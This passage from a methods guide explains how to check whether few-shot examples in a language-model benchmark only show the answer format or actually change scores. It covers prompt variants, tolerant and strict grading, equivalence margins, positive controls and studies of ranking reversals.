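None of these standard errors covers the choice of prompts. An evaluator who writes three example sets and tests each on 5,000 questions measures those three precisely but learns very little about how a fourth would perform. If the sets were drawn at random from a defined pool, and scores varied across that pool with a standard deviation of 2 points, the choice of sets would give the average of three a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.2 points, however many questions the benchmark had. Hand-picked sets are not a random sample, so this calculation doesn't apply to them, and any conclusion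 holds only for the prompts tested.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, make it affordable to cover a large pool. Running all of MMLU with 100 prompt templates would take about 1.4 million answers. Their method, PromptEval, collects a small share of these and predicts the rest:

1. It picks a template with the fewest answers so far, then one of the least-used questions that this template hasn't had. This keeps the sample balanced.
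2. It fits a model in which the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)), where θ is how favourable the template is and β is how difficult the question is. With θ = 0.5 and β = −0.5, the chance is 73%.
3. It estimates each template's score from the real marks where it has them and from the predicted chances elsewhere.
4. It sorts the scores and reads off quantiles. The median represents a typical prompt, the 5% quantile a poor one and the 95% quantile a very good one.

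More elaborate versions also use each template's features, such as dashes or line breaks, so that results for one template help estimate scores for similar ones. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the quantiles of scores across 100 templates using about as many model answers as two ordinary runs. It needed the fewest answers to estimate the median and more to estimate the extremes.

The researchers also ran all 100 templates on 15 open models to get true values for comparison. Across all of MMLU, the choice of template made relatively little difference, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst template averaged around 10 points for most models. Templates that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

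PromptEval estimates scores only for the pool of templates it receives, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose that pool. An evaluator could fill it with example sets instead of layouts, but the formula in step 2 suits example sets less well. It gives each template a single θ for all questions, so a favourable template should help on every question. A worked example that teaches one method would help mainly on the questions that need that method. PromptEval might still estimate the average score well, but it would be poor at finding those questions.

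### Rankings that reverse when two examples are added

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, take many of these precautions in testing whether examples change which model wins. They tested 15 open chat models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and Llama 3.2 families. Each model answered 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 11 of the models also answered 2,365 questions from each of three other benchmarks. A model's answer was the option letter it gave the highest probability, so there was no parser and no randomness between runs.

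Li and Ni combined four wordings of the instruction with four orders of the answer options, for 16 configurations. They tested every model on all 16, both without examples and with the same two solved examples. For each pair of models, they averaged the difference on each question over the 16 configurations, then calculated a paired standard error across questions. They kept the zero-shot and two-shot results separate. They reason that people report "two-shot accuracy" by name, so the number of examples is part of what a score means, while wording and option order are details to average over.

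On ARC-Easy this gives 105 pairs of models and 210 intervals. With ordinary 95% intervals, about ten would miss the true difference by chance. Li and Ni therefore extended each interval by 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.96, which gives about a 95% chance that all 210 contain the true differences. They named a winner only if the same model was clearly ahead both with and without examples.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Same winner | Winner reversed | Undecided |
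|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 105 | 93 | 5 | 7 |
| HellaSwag | 55 | 42 | 4 | 9 |
| MMLU | 55 | 43 | 3 | 9 |
| OpenBookQA | 55 | 43 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 270 | 221 | 16 | 33 |

In one of the 16 reversals, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and trailed it by 16.6 points with two examples. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni averaged this way throughout and got a single apparent winner for 15 of the 16 reversed pairs.

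Fifteen of the 16 reversals involve one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 88.5% without examples to 67.7% with them. Li and Ni traced the fall to how they had presented the examples. In the main experiment, they put both examples in the same message as the test question. In a follow-up with four models, they presented the same examples as earlier turns of the chat, with each question as a user's message and each answer letter as the model's reply. The table gives the percentage of correct answers averaged over the four wordings, with the options in their original order.

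| Model | No examples | Same message | Same message, worst wording | Chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88 | 67 | 37 | 89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63 | 33 | 27 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68 | 54 | 46 | 73 |
| Falcon3-3B | 86 | 88 | 88 | 88 |

The drop vanished when the examples were presented as chat turns instead of inside the user's message. The content of the examples was identical, so neither a misleading method nor an unlucky choice of example answers can explain the loss on its own. Unreadable output can't explain it either, since the scoring always produced a letter. Something about having solved questions inside the user's message lowered these models' scores, and one of the four wordings made the drop far larger for Llama-3.2-3B. For the two smallest models, switching to chat turns changed the examples' effect from a large loss to a gain of 5 to 10 points. An evaluator who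 had tried only the same-message version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the examples' effect.

Li and Ni also compared each model with itself, testing a random half of its 16 configurations against the other half, so any winner was false. Their method picked a false winner in 3.6% of 9,600 trials, compared with 18.7% when they averaged the zero-shot and two-shot results. False winners were more common for models whose scores varied a lot between configurations. Adding questions wouldn't remove this error, because it comes from giving the two halves different prompts.

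The winners of model comparisons mostly stayed the same on new prompts. Li and Ni wrote four more wordings after settling the results, and only one of the 93 consistent ARC-Easy winners changed. Exact rankings were much less stable. Li and Ni used two of the original wordings to work out the range of ranks each model could have, then checked those ranges on the other two. The ranges held for every model in at most two of six trials.

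A non-significant difference between two models doesn't show that they perform equally, so an undecided pair can't be counted as a tie. Qwen2-7B and Falcon3-7B differed by only 0.1 points without examples and 0.3 with them. They might well pass an equivalence test, but Li and Ni didn't run one.

The study covers only open models of up to 7 billion parameters, scored by option letter. Models that reason in writing before they answer might react differently to examples, but the study included none. In some families, larger models were also less sensitive to the prompt. Across all 32 prompts, ARC-Easy scores varied by 26 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by 1.1 points for the largest. Every two-shot prompt contained the same two examples, so the results can't show how much a different pair would have changed the scores.

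## Running the check from start to finish

A full check runs the benchmark under six prompts that differ only in their examples, and grades every answer both strictly and tolerantly. With 500 questions and a second run of the base prompt, that comes to 3,500 answers. The evaluator has to decide on the claim, the margin and the prompts before collecting any answers.

### The claim, the margin and the plan

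"The examples only show the format" is too vague to test, so the check needs a specific claim, such as "On questions like these, removing the five examples changes this model's score under tolerant grading by less than 4 points." The claim covers only one model because examples that don't help that model may still help another.

The 4 points are the equivalence margin, which should depend on how people will use the score. If readers will use it to choose between models that are 2 points apart, a 4-point margin is too wide. The evaluator then works out whether the benchmark has enough questions to test for that margin. If it doesn't, the check is still worth running for the interval it gives, but the evaluator should decide before seeing the results not to claim equivalence.

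*PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, recommends putting the plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting data. The evaluator may depart from the plan but has to explain each departure in the final report. For this check, the plan should contain the full prompts, the parser, the list of questions, the margin and the comparisons that will decide the claim. Registering the plan is especially useful here because the evaluator usually hopes to find no effect, and could get that result by switching to another set of trivial examples without saying so.

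The next step is a small pilot. *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to start with small runs and to adjust prompts on different questions from those used for the reported results. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final result.

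That split would leave too few questions for this check, although it makes sense for someone trying to get the best performance out of a model. Only 100 to 150 of 500 questions would remain for the comparison, and if 10% of them were discordant, the 90% interval would extend 4 to 5 points either way. The guidance itself says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. This check involves little tuning, so about 30 extra questions should be enough to expose a broken parser or a confusing template.

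### The six prompts

Suppose the benchmark consists of problems like the one about the discounted coat. Every prompt contains the test question and the same written rule, "End with a line that has 'Answer:' and then a number." The prompts differ in what else they contain:

| Prompt | Added material |
|---|---|
| Base | The benchmark's usual examples |
| Swapped | The same number of other examples from the same source, in the same layout |
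| Trivial | Easy examples on another subject, such as "Problem: How many days are in a week? Answer: 7" |
| Template | "Problem: [problem] [working] Answer: [number]" |
| Written rule | Nothing |
| Demonstrations | Worked solutions chosen to teach the methods that the benchmark needs |

If the benchmark's usual prompt has no written rule, the evaluator should add one to all six prompts and also run the original prompt. Otherwise the run without examples would differ from the base prompt in two ways, and nobody could tell which difference changed the score.

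When adding examples to a prompt, it is easy to change something else by accident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliable models are across prompts, uses five versions of each prompt, including one with three solved examples. For reasoning questions, the baseline version includes an instruction to answer with only the letter of the correct option, but the version with examples omits it. Any difference between the two scores therefore reflects both the added examples and the missing instruction. That may not matter in a broad audit of reliability, but it would make the result of this check impossible to interpret.

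The number of examples, their order, the separator between them and their place in the conversation should stay the same. When Li and Ni moved two examples from the user's message into earlier chat turns, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose by more than 50 points under one wording of the instruction.

The order of the examples matters most when the evaluator replaces only some of them. In the film-review experiment by Qiu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B was 88.2% accurate when misleading examples replaced 24 of the 32 at random positions, but 77.6% accurate when they replaced the last 24 before the test question.

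With lettered options, the swapped examples should have the same correct letters in the same order as the originals. Otherwise, an effect of the letters could be mistaken for an effect of content. But matching the letters also hides any effect they have in both sets, so the evaluator should add a run of the base prompt with the options inside the examples rearranged.

The trivial examples need to make sense. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested models on a copying task with no examples, with two examples, and with a scrambled text of the same length. The scrambled text changed accuracy significantly in 27 of 30 tests, but according to the paper, this comparison can't separate the benefit of real examples from the harm from scrambling. Coherent trivial examples reduce this problem but don't remove it. The three trivial sets that Alzahrani and colleagues used did not all have the same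 effect, so writing two or three sets is safer than relying on one.

### What a swap test can't detect

Suppose the model would score Z points without examples, the base set adds h_A points, and the swapped set adds h_B. A swap test estimates

(Z + h_A) − (Z + h_B) = h_A − h_B

If each set of examples adds 5 points to the score, the difference between sets is zero and the swap test passes. The test measures only the effect of using one set instead of another, so it can't detect a gain that comes from having examples at all.

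The base set and the swapped set are quite likely to help the model equally, because evaluators usually take both from the same source. In a benchmark about discounts, both sets will probably contain a problem that the model can solve by dividing by 0.8 or 0.75. The more similar the sets are, the more likely they are to pass the check and the less a pass means. A failure is more informative because both sets show the same answer format, so the format can't fully explain a difference in their scores.

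Removing the examples exposes shared help, because it compares Z + h_A with Z. But it also leaves the prompt without a finished answer, so the parse rate may fall. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) measured this effect in models that take audio as input, scoring format compliance separately from task performance. In one part of the study, every prompt stated the required format explicitly, yet a single example still raised compliance from 66.8% to 98.0% for BLSP-Emo and from 60.1% to 98.6% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Task performance stayed mostly stable as the number of examples grew, though it fluctuated when the models had to reason step by step. Under strict grading, the better formatting could easily have looked like better understanding of speech, so the comparison without examples needs tolerant grading.

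Trivial examples keep the layout but remove the subject matter and the methods. (Strictly speaking, comparing them with the base set is also a swap test, but with a second set chosen so that it can't give the same help.) The difficulty is that off-topic examples can distract a model. If they cost it d points, the comparison gives

(Z + h_A) − (Z − d) = h_A + d

A 5-point drop could then mean that the usual examples raise the score by 5 points, that the trivial ones lower it by 5 points, or that both effects contribute. The run with only the written rule separates these explanations because it estimates Z directly.

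| Comparison | What it isolates | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt run twice | Randomness between runs | Effects present in both runs |
| Base and swapped | The effect of these examples compared with similar ones | Help that both sets give |
| Base and written rule, tolerant grading | The total effect of the examples, apart from readability | Whether the model learned a method, copied a pattern or just wrote out more working |
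| The same pair, strict grading compared with tolerant | The parsing effect | Answers that even the tolerant grader can't recover |
| Base and trivial | The effect of the examples' subject matter and methods | Distraction by the trivial examples |
| Trivial and written rule | Distraction, or a benefit from seeing any solved example | Cases where the two cancel out |
| Template and written rule | The effect of seeing the layout with no content | Models that misread a placeholder |
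| Demonstrations and trivial | Whether the check can detect help at all | Models with no room to improve |

None of these comparisons fully separates a demonstration effect from a pattern effect. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) provides a useful extra measure, the copy rate, or the share of answers that match the last example's label. The paper also shuffles the labels among the examples. If shuffling barely changes the score and the copy rate is high, the model is probably following the format or the last label rather than learning from the content. As in the earlier check for repeated answers, the evaluator should compare the copy rate with how often the last example's label is correct.

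### Collecting and grading the answers

Once the prompts are ready, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the pilot questions under all six prompts and read every output. If the developer has published a score for the benchmark, check that the base prompt gives something close to it, since a hosting company may be running a degraded version of the model.
2. Correct any mistakes, then fix the prompts and the parser and register the plan.
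3. Run all the prompts during the same period, with the same provider and settings. Send each question under all six prompts before moving to the next question, so that a change in the service affects every prompt about equally.
4. Run the base prompt a second time, even at temperature zero. Answers can still vary there, for instance because of how the provider groups requests.
5. Repeat any requests that failed because of a service error. Count answers that hit the output limit separately for each prompt.
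6. Grade every output strictly and tolerantly. Anyone who grades by hand, and any language model used as a judge, should see the answer without the prompt that produced it.
7. Read a sample of outputs from each prompt and as many of the discordant questions as possible.
8. Calculate the paired differences and their intervals, and compare them with the margin.

Software can handle much of the repetition. In lm-evaluation-harness, for example, an evaluator can define several formats for one task and select one by adding its name to the command.

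Suppose the evaluator has decided to claim equivalence only if the swapped, trivial and written-rule runs all fall within the margin of the base prompt. The evaluator can then test each of the three comparisons at the 5% level without a correction, because a false claim would require every comparison to pass. Requiring all three to pass does lower the chance of showing equivalence when the examples really are harmless. If the evaluator instead looks through many comparisons for any significant difference, false alarms become more likely and a correction is needed.

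An evaluator who tests several example sets and collects repeated answers can analyse all the results together with a generalised linear mixed model. This kind of regression can estimate how much of the variation comes from the questions and how much from other sources. NIST, the US standards institute, demonstrated the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and reports that it often quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

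### The positive control

A check that finds no effect is more convincing if the same procedure can find an effect when there is one. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) gives an example from robotics, where a control program uses recorded demonstrations to choose its actions. Before studying which demonstrations work best, the researchers replaced each task's demonstrations with those of a different task. On 12 tasks, the success rate fell from 87.9% to 1.7%. In 207 attempts the program succeeded with the right demonstrations and failed with the wrong ones, and the reverse never happened. These results show that the program was using its demonstrations.

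The researchers also had trouble finding tasks where a smaller effect could show up. Of 73 further tasks they screened, 57 had success rates below 25% and four had rates above 85%, which left 12. Language benchmarks have the same problem. If a model already gets 97% of the questions right, demonstrations can add at most 3 points.

Demonstrations may also fail to help because the model doesn't need them, as Cheng and colleagues found for strong models on mathematics problems. That doesn't invalidate a narrow interval around zero, but the evaluator should then rule out a fault that keeps the examples from reaching the model, such as a template that silently drops them. A simple test is to include each of a few dozen questions, with its correct answer, among its own examples. If the score doesn't rise sharply, something is probably wrong with the software. These runs test only the software,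 so their results must stay out of the benchmark score.

### Two invented cases

The following table gives the percentage of correct answers in invented results. Each case is a different benchmark with 500 open questions. The evaluator has set the margin at 4 points, which is about the smallest that 500 questions can support with 80% power if 10% of them are discordant.

| Prompt | First case, strict | First case, tolerant | Second case, strict | Second case, tolerant |
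|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61.4 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 62.0 |
| Swapped | 61.0 | 61.6 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Trivial | 60.6 | 61.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| Template | 60.4 | 61.4 | 55.8 | 57.0 |
| Written rule | 54.2 | 61.4 | 49.6 | 56.8 |
| Demonstrations | 67.6 | 68.0 | 62.8 | 63.4 |

An evaluator who ran only the base and swapped prompts would see the same scores in both cases, 62.0% against 61.6%. The other comparisons tell the cases apart. The next table uses tolerant grading, with 90% intervals for tests of equivalence and 95% intervals for tests of difference.

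| Base prompt compared with | Right only with base | Right only with the other | Difference in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped, both cases | 21 | 19 | 0.4 | −1.7 to 2.5 (90%) |
| Trivial, first case | 24 | 20 | 0.8 | −1.4 to 3.0 (90%) |
| Written rule, first case | 25 | 22 | 0.6 | −1.7 to 2.9 (90%) |
| Trivial, second case | 45 | 17 | 5.6 | 2.6 to 8.6 (95%) |
| Written rule, second case | 44 | 18 | 5.2 | 2.1 to 8.3 (95%) |

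In the first case, all three intervals lie inside the margin, so the evaluator can say that the examples change the score by less than 4 points. The model scored 6.8 points higher with the demonstrations than with the trivial examples, which shows that it can learn from examples on this benchmark and that the procedure can detect this learning.

Strict grading alone would have greatly overstated how much the examples helped the model solve problems. The strict score fell by 7.2 points without the examples, but 6.6 of those points were a parsing effect. The model still solved nearly as many problems, but it often wrote the answer in the wrong form.

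The claim should be limited to the 4-point margin, because the intervals still allow for an effect of 2 points, which is about how much examples from the right subject added on MMLU. A 3-point margin would also have worked, but only barely, since the upper end of the interval for trivial examples is 2.98 before rounding. If there had been one more question that the model got right only with the base prompt, the upper end would have been 3.2.

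In the second case, the swap test gives the same reassuring result, but it is misleading. The score falls by 5.6 points with trivial examples. Distraction from the trivial examples can't explain much of that drop, because the score is almost as low with no examples (56.8%). The usual examples and the swapped ones must each be raising the score by about 5 points.

The result would have meant something else if the written rule alone had scored 61.8%, even if the scores for the base, swapped and trivial prompts had stayed the same. The model would have done about as well without examples as with the usual ones, so the trivial examples would have caused the drop.

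To find out how the examples help, the evaluator can read the 44 questions that the model got right only with the base prompt. If most of them need a method that appears in the examples, the most likely explanation is a demonstration effect. If the evaluator followed the screening rules, no example answer is correct for any test question, so copying answers can't explain the gain. Compared with the trivial examples, the demonstrations raised the score by 7.0 points and the supposed format examples raised it by 5.6, so the format examples gave most of the help that deliberate teaching did.

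### From results to conclusions

In the table below, "equal" means the whole 90% interval lies within the margin, and "lower" or "higher" means the 95% interval excludes zero. Scores are from tolerant grading unless otherwise noted.

| Result | Conclusion | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped, trivial and written rule all equal to base | The examples have no total effect larger than the margin | Keep the examples or drop them, and state the margin |
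| Written rule lower with strict grading but equal with tolerant | The examples mainly make answers readable | Use a better rule, a template or tolerant grading |
| Swapped equal, trivial and written rule both lower | Both example sets help the model with the task | Replace or remove the examples, or call the score few-shot |
| Swapped lower or higher | The choice of examples matters | Look for shared methods, copying and unusual example answers |
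| Trivial lower, written rule equal | The trivial examples distract the model | Write new trivial examples; there is no sign that the usual ones help |
| Trivial equal, written rule lower | Seeing almost any solved example helps | Compare the template run and the length of the working |
| Written rule higher | The usual examples do harm | Remove them, or test them as chat turns |
| Demonstrations no higher than trivial | The model may not need help, or the check may be faulty | Look at the room for improvement and plant some answers |
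| An interval crosses both zero and the margin | The data can't decide | Add questions, or report the interval without a verdict |

In the sixth row, trivial examples work as well as the usual ones and the written rule alone does worse. The examples are affecting more than readability, but they can't be teaching the benchmark's methods, since questions about the days of the week work just as well. Perhaps an example that includes some working leads the model to write out its own. If so, an instruction to show the working might have the same effect, which the evaluator can test with one more run.

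When a difference is significant but within the margin, the evaluator should report the estimate as well as the verdict, because some readers will need a narrower margin.

### Remedies

For a current chat or reasoning model, the simplest remedy is usually to delete the examples and rely on the written rule. In the second invented case, the score with the rule alone is 56.8% under tolerant grading but 49.6% under strict grading, so either the rule should be improved or the benchmark should use a tolerant grader. If answers must come from a fixed list, the rule should include that list, because even a tolerant grader can't match an answer that isn't one of the options.

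The template is the better choice in that case. With it, the model scored 57.0% under tolerant grading and 55.8% under strict grading, so it wrote nearly every answer in a readable form without seeing a solved problem. The evaluator still has to read some outputs, since some models copy a placeholder such as "[number]" into their answer.

If the model does need to see complete answers, the evaluator can replace the usual examples with trivial or unrelated ones, but should first check that the model scores the same with them as with the written rule under tolerant grading. This confirms that the examples neither help nor distract the model.

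Another option is to constrain the output so that the model can choose only tokens that fit the required format, such as a valid JSON object or a single letter. This makes nearly every answer readable, but allowing only a letter also stops the model from writing out its reasoning. It is better to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. The forced letter doesn't always match the reasoning before it, so the evaluator should compare the two in some of the responses.

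The last remedy is to keep the examples and report the score as few-shot. This is often best for an established benchmark, because changing the prompt would mean new scores couldn't be compared with old ones.

Any remedy produces a new base prompt, which needs its own check. Trying several remedies and keeping the highest-scoring one would bring back the selection problem that the check was meant to avoid.

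### Base models

A base model may respond to the written rule by adding another rule or inventing a new problem, and tolerant grading can't recover an answer that isn't there. The run without examples is then a poor measure of what the model can do. The main comparison has to be between the usual examples and trivial ones, preferably using two or three trivial sets and a set of real exam questions from an unrelated subject. If the usual examples beat all of them by a similar amount, one odd set is less likely to have caused the difference. But all the off-topic sets could still distract the model somewhat, so the conclusion will be weaker than for a chat model.

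For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can avoid parsing by comparing the probabilities of the options. The check should use the same scoring method as the published score. Lee and colleagues found that examples help much more when the scoring method is poorly suited to the task, so evaluators can't use a check that scores option letters to validate a benchmark that scores the full text of the options. For written answers, the prompt can end with "Answer:" so that the model only has to complete the line, and the software should stop the output before the model starts another problem.

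A base model's score will usually still be few-shot, and the check then measures how much of it depends on the content of the examples.

### Costly benchmarks

When the budget for answers is limited, the evaluator can get most of the information from two runs, one with the base prompt and one with the written rule alone. Both runs should cover all the questions and use both kinds of grading. For 500 questions, this takes 1,000 answers instead of 3,500. The evaluator should test trivial examples next only if the first comparison shows a difference or the benchmark will keep its examples anyway. The positive control can use a smaller random sample because it is meant to detect a large effect. The evaluator should register in advance this order and the results that would lead to further runs.

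The swap test is the natural one to drop, because it can't detect help that both sets of examples give. It is more useful when the task depends on its examples, as in the spectrum benchmark by Wong and colleagues, although even there it can't measure that shared help.

Re-scoring saved outputs takes almost no compute, so it should come before any new runs. If an evaluator has already published strict scores with and without examples, grading the same outputs more tolerantly may show that the whole difference came from parsing.

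### What to publish

Published scores rarely come with enough detail to repeat a run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting from a minimal list needed to rerun the test. The temperature was missing for 93.9% and the output limit for 95.6%. For ordinary benchmarks, the list doesn't include the prompt. Only 0.0% of cases had links to a registered plan.

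For a check of format examples, readers need:

- the complete text of every prompt, including separators and the division into chat messages
- the source of each example set, and how many sets the evaluator tried
- the model version, provider, dates, temperature, reasoning effort and output limit
- the code for both graders, with the parse rate and both scores for every prompt
- for each comparison, the number of questions right under both prompts, under neither, and under only one of them
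- the margin, the intervals, the registered plan and any departures from it
- the full outputs, unless releasing them would expose private test questions

The counts for each comparison are often missing, though they take up only one line. A reader who disagrees with a 4-point margin can use the counts to apply a different one without rerunning the model.

The evaluator should report what the check found with the headline score. For the second invented case, they could write: "The model scores 57.0% zero-shot with an answer template and tolerant grading. With the benchmark's five usual examples it scores 62.0%, and swapping those examples for similar ones makes little difference."
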